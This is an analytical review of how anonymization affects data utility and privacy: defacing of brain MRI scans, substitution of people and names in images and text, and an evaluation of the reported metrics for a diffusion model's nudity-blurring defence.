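PyDeface clearly did best on this measure, with no scan over the limit. However, a skilled attacker had the highest match rate on its scans in the 2021 photograph test, and it was not among ADNI's four finalists. On this evidence, choosing PyDeface over mri_reface avoids a few large measurement errors but somewhat raises the risk of identification.

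### Ages and conditions the programs were not built for

Although defacing cut into the brain in some scans, Buimer and colleagues found that measurements still largely matched those from the intact scans. Agreement averaged above 0.90 across brain regions in every age group. The 16 young adults were each scanned twice, a week apart, and defacing only the second scan did not noticeably reduce the average agreement between the two sessions. For a typical region, then, defacing added little noise compared with scanning the person again.

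But the lowest ICC for any region was 0.07, for cortical thickness at the right frontal pole, the very front of the brain, after fsl_deface in young adults. That region is hard to measure anyway, and 16 people is a small sample, but an average over all regions hides the low value. Defacing also introduced small biases that varied with age. After fsl_deface or mask_face, children's cortical volumes tended to come out too small, while mask_face tended to make the cortical surface area of older adults too large. Researchers studying how brains develop or age could mistake such a bias for a real change, though Buimer and colleagues leave open whether this would happen.

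Many studies scan people with Down syndrome because they have a very high lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease. Down syndrome also affects the shape of the head and face, and mri_reface replaces the face in a scan with one built from other groups of people. *Facial feature removal in magnetic resonance imaging scans* (Russell, Rafii and colleagues, 2026) found that mri_reface altered brain voxels in the scans of 2 of 39 adults with Down syndrome and none of 78 matched controls, a difference that could be due to chance. A small change to one setting fixed both scans, but Russell and colleagues excluded them so that every scan in the comparison had the same settings.

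In the remaining 37 people, they tested whether defacing changed 151 regional measurements differently than it did in the controls. The difference was significant in 21 regions at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would give seven or eight, but in none after correction for the number of tests. With so few people, that correction could hide a real effect. More reassuringly, the differences were small, at about 0.01 mm for average cortical thickness. They also tested how well each region distinguished people with Down syndrome from the controls, which is closer to what a researcher wants from the data. Defacing made no significant difference to this after correction.

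For some patients, the medically important tissue is in the face. *Development of a defacing algorithm to protect the privacy* (2025) describes a program run on 829 radiotherapy scans of head and neck cancer. The program defaced 96% of them automatically, and the other 4% needed someone to outline the eyes first. The researchers also had to check whether the area marked for radiation overlapped the region they had removed. If the two overlap, defacing destroys information that the scan was made to record, even when the mask is placed perfectly.

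### Checking every scan

Because a few scans go badly wrong, several projects check them one at a time. ADNI's trained analysts inspect every defaced image to confirm that the face has gone and the brain is intact, and they reprocess any image that fails. This would catch the kind of damage Russell and colleagues found. It might not catch the two large mri_reface errors in the atrophy study, where Rubbert and colleagues looked at the defaced scans and saw nothing obviously wrong. (They used an older version of the program.)

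Defacing can also make it harder to judge the quality of the original scan. If someone moves their eyes in the scanner, faint copies of the eyes appear in the air in front of the face and across the brain, where they are much harder to see. Defacing programs often blank that air, and mri_reface replaces bright traces in it because they can help identify a person. In *Removing facial features from structural MRI images biases visual quality assessment* (Provins, Savary and colleagues, 2025), four trained raters scored 185 scans from 1 to 4, both intact and after defacing with PyDeface. The defaced versions scored only about 0.05 points higher on average, but the gain was larger for poor scans, some of which rose by a whole category. Automatic quality measures were mostly unaffected. ADNI defaces its MRI scans before the main quality check, so its inspectors may have the same difficulty, although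 Provins and colleagues tested a different program.

Inspecting thousands of scans by hand is slow, so Khodaei Dolouei and colleagues built DefaceQA to automate part of it. They trained it on the 800 defaced scans, from 91 people, that raters had labelled as adequate or inadequate in their visual inspection. For each scan, DefaceQA draws the head from five angles before and after defacing and computes how similar the pictures are. It also computes the shares of head and brain voxels that the defacing program removed. A classifier learns to predict the human label from these numbers and the name of the program. The similarity scores include SSIM, which image researchers use to show that an edit preserved a picture, so a high score here means that the face is still there.

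Under a lenient standard that allowed traces of one facial feature, the best classifier was right 85% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for always guessing the more common label. It caught 82% of the inadequately defaced scans, or 74% when it wasn't given the name of the defacing program. Some of the errors reflect unclear labels, because the human raters agreed on 91–95% of scans under the lenient standard and on as few as 76% under a strict one.

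At that level of accuracy, DefaceQA could help analysts decide which scans to check first, but it would miss too many remaining faces to replace the analysts. It is also trained only to predict whether a human rater would say the face is gone. It uses brain loss to help make that prediction, but doesn't test whether the scan still gives the right measurements.

An archive can test whether removing faces changes medical measurements, because it has both versions of every scan before release. *A generalisable head MRI defacing pipeline* (2025) evaluated defacing on 2,566 scans of patients with meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining, by running the same software on the intact and defaced scans. It used Dice scores, which measure overlap, to compare the outlines of the brain and its labelled regions. This check can detect registration errors that leave no visible mark, and the archive can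 correct scans with low scores before anyone downloads them.

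## Replacing people and names instead of deleting them: tests on later tasks

The brain-scan studies ran existing software on both versions of a scan. People also use anonymized photographs and text to train new models, which then have to work on unaltered material. Researchers measure the effect of anonymization on these models by training one on the originals and another on the altered copies, then testing both on originals that neither has seen. The difference in score is the utility loss for that task. Researchers can use the same test to compare deletion, which blurs or blanks out the sensitive part, with *substitution*, which replaces it with an invented person or name.

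### Finding people after training on altered ones

Hukkelås and Lindseth (2023), in *Does Image Anonymization Impact Computer Vision Training?*, altered either the faces or the whole bodies in training photographs. They then measured how well the trained models outlined people in street scenes, and how well they located points on the body, such as elbows and knees, in everyday pictures. The scores are average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100:

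| Altered in the training set | Originals | Blurred | Greyed out | Replaced by generated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, street scenes | 35.0 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 35.0 |
| Whole bodies, street scenes | 35.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 20.3 |
| Faces, points on the body | 65.2 | 53.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 |

A model trained only on images where people are grey silhouettes detects almost nobody in real street scenes. Training on generated bodies instead preserved more than half of the original score. It probably protects privacy as well as the grey patch does, because DeepPrivacy2, the program that drew the bodies, never receives the pixels inside the mask. All three methods used the same masks, so this is a fair comparison of substitution with deletion.

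Altering faces made no difference in the street scenes, partly because the software found a face on only a quarter of the people. It mattered more when the task was to locate points on the body, which include the eyes, ears and nose.

The remaining loss depends on how good the replacements are. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a 2024 paper, reports that a detector trained on people generated by a diffusion model, a newer kind of generator, did as well as one trained on the original images, while training on DeepPrivacy2's generated people lowered the detector's precision.

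### How Unsafe2Safe edits a photograph

*Unsafe2Safe* (Dinh and Jin, 2026) extended substitution to anything private in a photograph, including name tags, documents and posters. In the first step of its pipeline, a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture, checks each photograph against nine categories of private content and flags it if any might apply. On a labelled test set, the model flagged 97.5% of the private pictures, and about a fifth of its flags were false alarms.

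For each flagged photograph, the same model writes two captions. The private caption describes everything visible, and the public one leaves out identities, brand names and readable text. A language model then receives the public caption, without the picture, and is instructed to propose at least three new traits per person, such as hair, skin tone or gender, and plain replacements for risky objects. Another prompt merges the public caption and the changes into one short description, and an image editor redraws the photograph to match.

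Some edits ruin the scene. Dinh and Jin therefore filtered the COCO photographs that they used to train an editor of their own, with the score

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{CLIP}(c_{\text{public}},\, x')}{\mathrm{CLIP}(c_{\text{public}},\, x)}$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $x'$ the edited one and $c_{\text{public}}$ the public caption. They discarded every edit that scored 0.7 or less, which removed 7.35% of the set and left 47,623 of 51,401 pictures. An unedited photograph scores exactly 1, so the filter catches edits that lose the scene but not edits that fail to remove anything private.

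The paper describes the method as rewriting only the sensitive regions, but the pipeline has no mask, so nothing prevents the editor from changing other pixels. Its edits are therefore less strictly confined than a blur applied inside a box.

### Quality, cheating, privacy and utility

Dinh and Jin group their measures into four categories, including quality and utility. *Quality* is the CLIP score between the edited photograph and its public caption. *Utility* is performance on a later task, such as the accuracy of a classifier trained on the edited photographs and tested on originals.

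*Privacy* covers four scores. The first is the similarity between each original face and the closest face in the edited version, according to a face-recognition network. The second is the overlap between the readable text in the two versions. The third is a vision-language model's rating, from 0 to 100, of how hard it would be to link the two pictures. The fourth is how evenly the people in the edited set are spread across racial categories.

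*Cheating* is measured by SSIM and LPIPS between the original and the edited photograph, but contrary to usual practice, a bigger change counts as better. An anonymizer could produce realistic pictures that are useful for training by copying most of the original, and these scores detect such copying. But they are computed over the whole picture, so they can't show whether the copied part was private, and an editor that repainted the walls but left every face intact could score well. On Indoor67, a collection of 67 kinds of indoor scene, DeepPrivacy2 has an SSIM of 0.96 and Unsafe2Safe 0.65. DeepPrivacy2 therefore does worse on this measure, although someone evaluating localized redaction would take the same figures as a sign that it did less unnecessary damage.

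The cheating scores also don't account for a shortcut in the pipeline. The merging prompt requires the new description to fit the photograph's category, such as "bar", which gives the editor the answer to the task later used to measure utility. This didn't obviously help, but a redactor that doesn't know what the recipient will do with the pictures couldn't use this shortcut.

### What the classifiers lost

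The table gives the main results. Figures before the slash are for Caltech101, a collection of pictures of objects, and figures after it are for Indoor67. FaceAnon is another program that replaces faces.

| Training set | Accuracy (%) | Face similarity | Text similarity | Model's privacy rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 94.3 / 83.9 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 7.7 / 0.8 |
| Unsafe2Safe, merged description | 92.9 / 80.7 | 0.34 / 0.23 | 0.49 / 0.21 | 12.7 / 14.9 |
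| Unsafe2Safe, proposed changes only | 94.8 / 77.1 | 0.37 / 0.21 | 0.52 / 0.24 | 14.0 / 21.4 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 94.6 / 84.0 | 0.39 / 0.35 | 0.96 / 0.87 | 11.1 / 0.8 |
| FaceAnon | 94.8 / 84.0 | 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.94 / 0.77 | 8.8 / 1.2 |
| Flagged photographs left out | 83.5 / 51.1 | – | – | – |

Caltech101 is a weak test of utility loss. The detector flagged only about 22% of its training pictures, and 14 of the 19 versions of Unsafe2Safe that Dinh and Jin tried gave slightly higher accuracy than the original pictures. The classifier had also been pretrained on a large general photo collection, which probably made up for some of the damage.

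Indoor67 is more informative, because the detector flagged about 60% of its training pictures. Unsafe2Safe lost between 1.3 and 6.8 points there across the editors and prompts that Dinh and Jin tried. The face-replacement programs lost nothing, but they left most of the text readable. A loss of about 3 points may well be acceptable in exchange for removing that text, though the paper's description of the results as "comparable" to training on raw images is a little generous.

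Leaving out the flagged photographs, which resembles blocking a whole output, was far worse, at 51.1%. Much of the loss presumably comes from shrinking the training set from 3,991 photographs to 1,605. Dinh and Jin didn't train on photographs with the same private content blurred or blanked, so their results show that substitution works better than discarding photographs, but not that it works better than deleting only the private content.

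The privacy figures are less conclusive than the accuracy figures. The rating model was instructed to score identical pairs 0, yet the original Caltech101 photographs averaged 7.7, so Unsafe2Safe's 12.7 is only 5 points above the score for unaltered photographs. Face similarity is an average, not a match rate, and the tests on defaced scans showed how much the match rate depends on the attacker. The same model flagged private content and extracted the text for the text score, so both steps would miss any writing it can't read.

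Edits can also improve results on a later task for reasons unrelated to preservation. Dinh and Jin trained a model to answer questions about photographs and got 60.6% accuracy with the originals and 70.9% with the edited ones. The edited photographs can't contain more of the original content than the originals do, so something else must explain the gain. Similar accuracy with edited and original photographs therefore doesn't prove that the content survived.

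### Stand-ins for names in text

The simplest form of deletion replaces each sensitive word in a text with a blank, while substitution replaces it with a realistic alternative, such as "David Smith" for "John Doe". In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) compared the two on more than 10,000 customer-service conversations. Their method uses a language model running on the organization's own computers to substitute names, addresses and all numbers.

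They measured privacy as the share of labelled personal details removed. To measure utility, they asked another language model questions about the conversations, such as the customer's name. They also trained a small model to predict from the altered text alone how positive or negative the original conversation was, on a scale from −1 to 1.

| Method | Details removed | Correct answers that depend on a name or similar detail | Average prediction error |
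|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 98% | 26% | 0.417 |
| Substitution, same detector | 98% | 75% | 0.055 |
| Substitution by a language model | 99% | 96% | 0.029 |
| Presidio (a Microsoft tool) | 56% | 52% | 0.030 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same detector and differ in what happens to the words it flags. The detector flags words to which a language model assigns low probability, including many that aren't names, so deletion looks worse here than it would with a more careful redactor. Presidio's prediction error is low mostly because it changes little of the text.

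The 96% also depends on a step that many recipients couldn't perform. Before scoring, Albanese and colleagues used a record of the swaps to change the stand-ins back to the real names where needed. This is reasonable for a company that sends altered text to an outside model and restores the names in the answer. A researcher who receives only the altered conversations would get the wrong customer name, "David Smith". The question test also used only 50 conversations.

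### Anonymized prompts and the answers they get

Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, tested a compromise between blanks and realistic names. Their tool replaces each sensitive item with a numbered tag, so London becomes "location 1" throughout a prompt and Berlin becomes "location 2". They gave five language models 6,210 questions from 11 benchmarks, with and without the tags, and restored the original names in the answers before scoring them.

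Most losses were small. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from 0.88 to 0.83 on medical questions. But on a benchmark that requires finding and combining facts from supplied documents, it fell from 0.80 to 0.32, and the other four models' scores also fell sharply. The number of tagged items didn't explain the difference, because a set of long reasoning puzzles had nearly as many, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.70 on those puzzles both with and without tags.

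The puzzles mainly require a reader to tell the characters apart, which numbered tags allow. When Deußer and colleagues used the same tag for every item of a kind, the score dropped to 0.58, and with a single marker for everything, to 0.52. Much of the damage from plain deletion therefore comes from losing track of which person or place a sentence refers to, and a redactor can preserve that information without inventing anything.

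Some of the other losses come from poor detection. In a question about solar eclipses, the tool replaced "Earth" and "Sun" with location tags, and the model chose the wrong answer. In a medical question, the tool tagged three of the four answer options as products and turned "his wife" into a woman with an invented full name. Telling GPT-4o mini that the prompt was anonymized made no consistent difference. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may perform better on text with gaps.

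### False content that looks right

Unlike a visible gap, a good stand-in doesn't show that anything was removed. This keeps a later task running, but it can also mislead the reader. One of the benchmark questions asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. When the tool replaced "Europe" with a tag, the model answered with a meaningless placeholder, an obvious failure. If the tool had written "Asia" instead, the model might have answered "Japan", and restoring the original name would have produced a fluent but false statement about Europe.

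Similarity scores tend to favour realistic stand-ins over category tags. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) compared 1,123 altered queries with the originals using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are according to a language model's internal representation of their words. Queries with realistic stand-ins scored 94.9%, and those with category tags scored 81.6%. Stand-ins score high because one name resembles another, and Jathanna didn't test whether they led to better answers. A realistic stand-in such as a fake city can still make an answer useless, so when a user asks for pharmacies near a street address, the system normally changes only the house number, by 2 to 8.

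Jathanna also had a language model try to recover the hidden details. It recovered none of 196 details replaced with stand-ins and 3 of 196 replaced with tags. This difference is too small to show that stand-ins are safer.

The content that Unsafe2Safe invents changes who appears in the pictures. After editing with the merged description, the share of white people among those detected in the Caltech101 photographs fell from 80% to 38%, and the share of Black people rose from 3% to 26%. Dinh and Jin count this as better privacy, and it does make individuals harder to link to their originals. But anyone who used the edited set to study who appears in photographs would get a false answer, and the classifier's accuracy would not reveal the error. Dinh and Jin did detect the invented content in one check, which scored how well a text describes the original photograph on a 0–100 scale. The public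 captions scored 78.9 and the merged descriptions 58.3, but this check covers only the text that guides the editor, not the finished pictures.

An invented face can also harm someone else if it looks like them. *Face De-Identification*, a survey of the field by Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026), requires that an altered face match neither the original person nor any other real person. The face score in Unsafe2Safe compares each new face only with the original picture, so it can't detect a match with anyone else.

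In *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks*, Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues (2024) object to false stand-ins in medical and legal documents, where replacing "broken arm" with "bird flu" could cause serious mistakes. They instead replace a detail with a broader term that is still true. A language model proposes several such terms, from specific to vague, then tries to guess the original from each one and its context. The program keeps the most informative term from which the model can't guess the original. In their tests, this raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the details. Based on the puzzle results, numbering the broader terms may also help, since readers otherwise can't distinguish two people who both become "a relative".

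Substitution is better when the recipient needs realistic material but not the particular facts, as in training a program to detect pedestrians. For a medical record or a piece of evidence, a true but vaguer term or a visible blank is safer. A test on a later task can help distinguish these situations if it counts wrong answers separately from missing ones. The benchmarks used by Deußer and colleagues gave zero both to the meaningless placeholder and to a confident claim that the euro had fallen when it had risen, but only the second would mislead a reader.

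## Blurring nudity in generated images: what the reported scores measure

Disciplined Diffusion, which Zhang and colleagues described in May 2026, blurs harmful content instead of replacing it, so a viewer should be able to see that something is missing. It runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and was tested on nudity. According to the reported scores, it removes nearly all the nudity and leaves harmless pictures as good as before, but most of those scores measure something narrower than they appear to, and some contradict one another.

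### How the system decides what to blur

A small added network adjusts the prompt's embedding so that harmful prompts lie close together and away from harmless ones. The system finds the 11 most similar prompts in a stored harmful set and the 11 most similar in a harmless set, and a classifier turns these similarities into a score between 0 and 1. Using several neighbours avoids some false alarms. For example, the nearest neighbour of "a man licking a woman's hair" is an explicit prompt, because of one word, but the system correctly allowed the prompt based on its score over all the neighbours.

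If the prompt passes, the user gets the model's picture unchanged. If it doesn't, the system draws a provisional picture, keeps it back, and looks for the parts that carry the harmful meaning. It first computes a reference embedding, $r$, which is an average of the harmful neighbours weighted towards those nearest the prompt. It then divides the compressed version of the picture into a grid of patches, adds random noise to one patch at a time, and decodes each disturbed version. The sensitivity of the patch in row $i$ and column $j$ is

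$$\Delta_{ij} = \max\{0,\; S(x_0, r) - S(\hat{x}_{ij}, r)\}$$

where $x_0$ is the provisional picture, $\hat{x}_{ij}$ is the picture with that patch disturbed, and $S$ is the CLIP similarity between a picture and the reference.

Suppose the picture of the old man on the bench has a similarity of 0.26 to a reference for smoking. If adding noise to the patch with the cigarette lowers this to 0.22, the patch has a sensitivity of 0.04. Adding noise to the bicycle leaves the similarity at 0.26, so the bicycle's sensitivity is 0. The method depends on CLIP detecting the harmful object, so it should work better for a naked body than for a cigarette. It may also underrate harm that appears twice. If two people are naked, adding noise to one could leave the similarity almost unchanged, because the other still matches the reference.

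To turn the sensitivities into a mask, the system uses Otsu's method, a standard way to split a set of values into a low group and a high group. It tries every cutoff $t$ and keeps the one that maximizes

$$\sigma_b^2(t) = a_0(t)\,a_1(t)\,\big(\mu_0(t)-\mu_1(t)\big)^2$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares of values in the two groups and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are their averages. The high group becomes the mask, and the system applies a Gaussian blur inside it, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

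Otsu's method always puts part of the picture in the high group, even when the picture contains nothing harmful, so a harmless picture that reaches this stage by mistake will lose some of its content. The pixels outside the mask don't change, so a background-fidelity score would always be perfect. The loss from a redaction depends on how much of the picture the mask covers and what lies under it, and Zhang and colleagues report neither.

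The system may not actually blur images. In discussing four example pictures, Zhang and colleagues write that the outputs are "restructured" rather than blurred, and they describe one in which two partly naked figures have become fully clothed. A Gaussian blur can't add clothes, so either the examples come from a different version of the system or the paper's blurring formula doesn't describe what the system does. The difference matters a lot to users, because a redrawn picture may keep little of the original outside the harmful region.

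### The reported results

The tests use four sets of harmful prompts. I2P contributes 931 sexual prompts that people wrote for an online gallery. Two sets come from SneakyPrompt, a program that rewords forbidden prompts until they get past a filter. NSFW-56k consists of machine-written captions for pornographic images. To measure success, Zhang and colleagues use NudeNet, a program that finds exposed body parts in a picture, and calculate the nudity removal rate:

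$$\text{NRR} = 1 - \frac{\text{parts detected with the defence on}}{\text{parts detected with it off}}$$

Disciplined Diffusion scores 96.7% on I2P, 98.4% and 99.5% on the SneakyPrompt sets, and 99.7% on NSFW-56k.

The harmless prompts are 25,000 COCO captions. On these, the defended model's average CLIP score is 24.45, compared with 24.56 for the undefended model, and LPIPS is 0.78 for both.

The test set-up comes from *SafeGen* (2024), which introduced a rival defence that retrains part of the model to draw a mosaic over nudity. Nearly all the scores for the undefended model and the older defences are identical to those in that paper, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the models again. If so, the scores of 24.45 and 24.56 come from separate experiments. *SafeGen* reports a benign CLIP score of 24.33 for its own method in one table and 24.60 in another, apparently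 with the same settings. The gap of 0.11 is less than half that difference, so it is equally weak evidence that there is a loss and that any loss is small.

### What an LPIPS of 0.78 compares

Zhang and colleagues say their LPIPS score measures the difference from the original Stable Diffusion output. Two identical images have an LPIPS of 0, so the undefended model should score 0 when compared with its own output for the same prompt and seed. Its reported score is 0.78, so the comparison must use some other reference.

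The likely explanation comes from *SafeGen*, which compares each generated picture with the COCO photograph that the caption originally described. Its undefended model scores 0.782. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which presents another defence, also uses COCO photographs as the reference and gets 0.7562 for the undefended model. A caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many different pictures and doesn't specify which dog or beach was in the photograph. The generated picture is therefore very different from the photograph even without a defence, and blurring part of it makes little difference to the distance between them.

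LPIPS changes little even when images are clearly damaged. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, the strongest setting of a defence called Safe Latent Diffusion worsened FID from 25.22 to 36.46 but raised LPIPS only from 0.7562 to 0.7699. All the methods that Zhang and colleagues compare have LPIPS scores between 0.78 and 0.80, so a tie at 0.78 gives almost no information about what redaction preserves.

The comparison that Zhang and colleagues describe would be easy to make. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) averages 1 − LPIPS over pairs of images, a score it calls prior preservation. It computes this score on prompts designed to produce nudity, where the defence has to act, and plots it against the share of pictures that come out safe. The plot is effectively a risk-utility map, though the paper doesn't call it one. *SafeGen* instead asked 82 participants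 to rate, from 1 to 10, how similar its harmless pictures were to the undefended model's. It scored 8.36, the highest of the defences tested.

### Averages over pictures that nobody redacted

The CLIP score for harmless prompts has a different weakness, because the average includes every picture that passed the safety check and lost nothing. If the system flags a share $p$ of harmless prompts, and redaction lowers the score of each of those pictures by $c$ points on average, then

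$$\text{average drop} = p \times c$$

Taken at face value, the reported drop of 0.11 could mean that 11% of users with harmless requests lose one point each, or that about 1% lose ten points each and get pictures that hardly match their captions. The average is the same in both cases, though a service would probably want to treat them very differently.

Reporting $p$ would separate the two, but Zhang and colleagues give flag rates only for harmful prompts, at five settings of the safety threshold. The omission is surprising because they present the system partly as a fix for false alarms. They also chose the default threshold, 0.05, because it left the fewest harmful pictures on average, without measuring how each setting affected harmless users.

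The default threshold may be aggressive. According to the paper's formula, a high score means a harmless prompt and the system flags anything below the threshold, so raising the threshold should flag more prompts. In the results, however, raising it from 0.05 to 0.25 flags fewer, with the rate on I2P falling from 98% to 91%. The prompt about licking hair also passed because its score was below the threshold. Both results make sense if a high score actually means a harmful prompt. The system would then flag any prompt that scores above 0.05, which could include a fair number of harmless ones.

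The nearest thing to a cost per redaction is in a test of the system's components. Zhang and colleagues ran one version that blocks every flagged prompt and another that skips the safety check and redacts every picture. The harmful prompts here are a SneakyPrompt set:

| Version | Nudity removed | CLIP, harmful prompts | CLIP, harmless prompts | LPIPS, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0% | 21.77 | 24.56 | 0.78 |
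| Blocks flagged prompts | 74.5% | 21.38 | 24.38 | 0.79 |
| Redacts every picture | 65.2% | 23.15 | 23.60 | 0.81 |
| Full system, component test | 92.8% | 17.79 | 24.45 | 0.78 |
| Full system, main results | 99.5% | 15.23 | 24.45 | 0.78 |

Redacting every harmless picture lowers the CLIP score by 0.96, nearly nine times the drop reported for the full system. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which changes how the model generates every picture, lowers it by 1.53. The 0.96 figure is uncertain, because the paper's discussion of the same test gives the score after redaction as 24.4 instead of 23.60, which would make the drop 0.16.

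Averaging over many prompts can hide a benefit of redaction as well as a loss. Returning a black rectangle for flagged prompts gives a benign score of 24.38, and redacting the image instead gives 24.45, an advantage of 0.07 points. A user whose harmless prompt was flagged could gain a lot from getting most of a picture instead of none, but that gain barely shows in an average over 25,000 captions, most of which presumably passed the check.

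### The user whose picture was redacted

Even an accurate measure of what each redaction loses on COCO captions would describe only false alarms. These captions ask for nothing harmful, so the mask falls on whatever has the highest sensitivity. The more important case for localized redaction is a request that is partly harmful and partly legitimate. The paper doesn't measure usefulness in that case, since its CLIP score for harmful prompts improves when the image loses the setting as well as when it loses the nudity.

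Zhang and colleagues point out that their four examples keep the dramatic lighting, the groups of figures and the artistic style. All four come from I2P, and several of the originals look like classical paintings of mythological scenes, which someone might well want without caring about the nudity. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the redacted images with users or on a specific task, so we don't know whether they would satisfy that person. A paired LPIPS score wouldn't show this either, because it is another broad measure.

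Other research has tested blurring on real tasks. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (Yang, Yau and colleagues, 2021) obscured the faces in a standard collection of photographs and measured how well models could still recognize what was in them. Accuracy fell by at most 1.0%, and what the models had learned transferred equally well to four other tasks. Most of the categories aren't people, so the blur rarely covered the thing the model had to recognize. Blurring nudity in a picture generated from a prompt about a human figure would often cover it.

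Artists are among the users most likely to have their work redacted by mistake. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks and found that they wrongly flagged already-censored contemporary art significantly more often than the nudes in WikiArt, an online collection of paintings. The classifiers' results on the censored works also differed significantly. An artist's chance of having a picture blurred therefore depends partly on which classifier the service uses.

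### Two figures for the same removal rate

The component test and the main results also differ on safety, with removal rates of 92.8% and 99.5% for what should be the same system on the same kind of prompts. The lower figure may be a copying error, because *SafeGen* reports exactly 92.8%, with the same CLIP score of 17.79, for its own method. But other results fit the lower figure better. Zhang and colleagues tested five combinations of Disciplined Diffusion with other defences, and removal rates ranged from 94.8% to 98.2%. Adding defences would be expected to raise the rate, and all five rates are above 92.8% but below 99.5%.

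The other versions in the table are harder to explain. At the default threshold, the system flags 99% of the prompts in both SneakyPrompt sets. Blocking those should remove nearly all the nudity, but the removal rate in the table is only 74.5%. Redacting every picture, instead of 99% of them, should make almost no difference, yet removal drops to 65.2%, and the pictures match the harmful prompts better than the undefended ones do. Skipping the safety check may also have left the system without a good reference embedding, which would lead to badly placed masks. In that case, the benign score of 23.60 comes from a redactor that works differently from the real one. That score is still the best available estimate of what is lost to redaction, but it isn't reliable.

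The highest removal rate, 99.7%, has a similar problem. The system fails to flag 6% of the prompts in NSFW-56k, and it returns the undefended picture for those. For removal across all the prompts to reach 99.7%, those pictures could contain at most 0.3% of the nude parts, a twentieth of their proportional share. That is possible if the missed prompts are much milder than the rest, but Zhang and colleagues don't show that they are.

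### Harm detectors that disagree

Zhang and colleagues also checked the redacted pictures with a second detector, the safety checker distributed with Stable Diffusion. It still flagged pictures as harmful for 14% to 24% of harmful prompts, depending on the prompt set and the threshold. At the default threshold, the rates were 14% on I2P, 17% on NSFW-56k, and 18% and 20% on the two SneakyPrompt sets.

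The difference in units explains only part of the gap, since NudeNet's figure counts body parts and the checker's counts prompts. A chart of the I2P results shows about 170 detections in the largest of six body-part categories, so there were at most about 1,000 detections in the undefended pictures. Removing 96.7% of them leaves no more than 34, in at most 34 pictures. If both tests used all 931 prompts once, the checker flagged about 130 of them.

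Neither detector can reliably show which count is closer to the true number. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested both on images labelled by three annotators. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful images that a detector flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. On AI-generated sexual images, NudeNet scored 0.596 and the Stable Diffusion checker 0.727. Both did better on real photographs, at 0.650 and 0.833. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), the checker matched human labels on 59.0% of 400 generated images, while OpenAI's moderation service matched them on 89.2%.

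Detectors often miss nudity in artistic styles. When Qu and colleagues redrew realistic images that detectors had classified correctly as oil paintings, the detectors generally made more mistakes as the style got stronger. This matters for I2P because the undefended pictures tend to look like paintings. If NudeNet misses a painted nude both before and after redaction, the picture is left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the removal rate, so the rate can be close to 100% while the nudity is still there.

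False alarms can be just as common. *TEA* (2026) used prompts from an attack benchmark to generate pictures with FLUX.1-dev, a newer model, without any defence. NudeNet flagged 67.90% of the pictures, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained to judge safety, rated 11.50% of them as unsafe. The researchers suggest that more realistic skin texture may set off a body-part detector. *Beyond the Safety Tax* used two detectors together and measured an unsafe rate of 9% on SneakyPrompt prompts, but its researchers put the rate at 0% after looking at the pictures themselves. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) reviewed 1,800 detections by hand and found both false alarms and misses, with low accuracy overall.

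Papers also use different detector settings. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) requires a confidence of 0.7 from NudeNet and counts only four kinds of exposed body part. Zhang and colleagues also count bellies, which appear in many beach pictures. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raised the required confidence to 0.8 to reduce false alarms and rescored its outputs with a second kind of detector. Its researchers point out that when detectors rank defences differently, the rankings alone don't show which detector is right about a given picture, so they used human judgments for that.

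Human annotators don't fully agree either. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators in *UnsafeBench* scored 0.47 and those who labelled the 400 generated images scored 0.786. A study can at least report this disagreement, which a single detector's percentage doesn't show.

### What a blur leaves behind

Blurred pictures are especially hard for a detector to judge. NudeNet may miss a body part under the blur, which is then counted as removed even though anyone looking at the picture can tell what it is. NudeNet can also detect nudity in a blur where no anatomy is recognizable. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that this can happen with a retrained model that sometimes blurs bodies by itself.

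The best evidence on how people see covered nudity comes from the user study in *SafeGen*. Participants looked at 100 pictures made from harmful prompts, after a program had detected the naked areas and covered them with a dense mosaic. On average, they still considered 45.83% of the pictures sexually explicit. Opinions varied widely, because some participants felt that the mosaic had dealt with the problem and others still saw a sexual picture. The study tested a mosaic instead of a Gaussian blur, and some pictures may have been explicit because the program missed naked areas. Even so, the study suggests that hiding body parts doesn't always make a picture acceptable, and NudeNet can measure only whether they are hidden.

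Machines can also recognize things through a blur that people can't. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016) blurred photographs of 40 people with YouTube's face-blurring tool and could not identify anyone by eye. A simple neural network trained on other blurred photographs of the same people identified 57.75% of the faces correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing and 95% on the unblurred faces. Mosaics hid identities less well, and the network recognized over 95% of the faces even with the largest squares tested.

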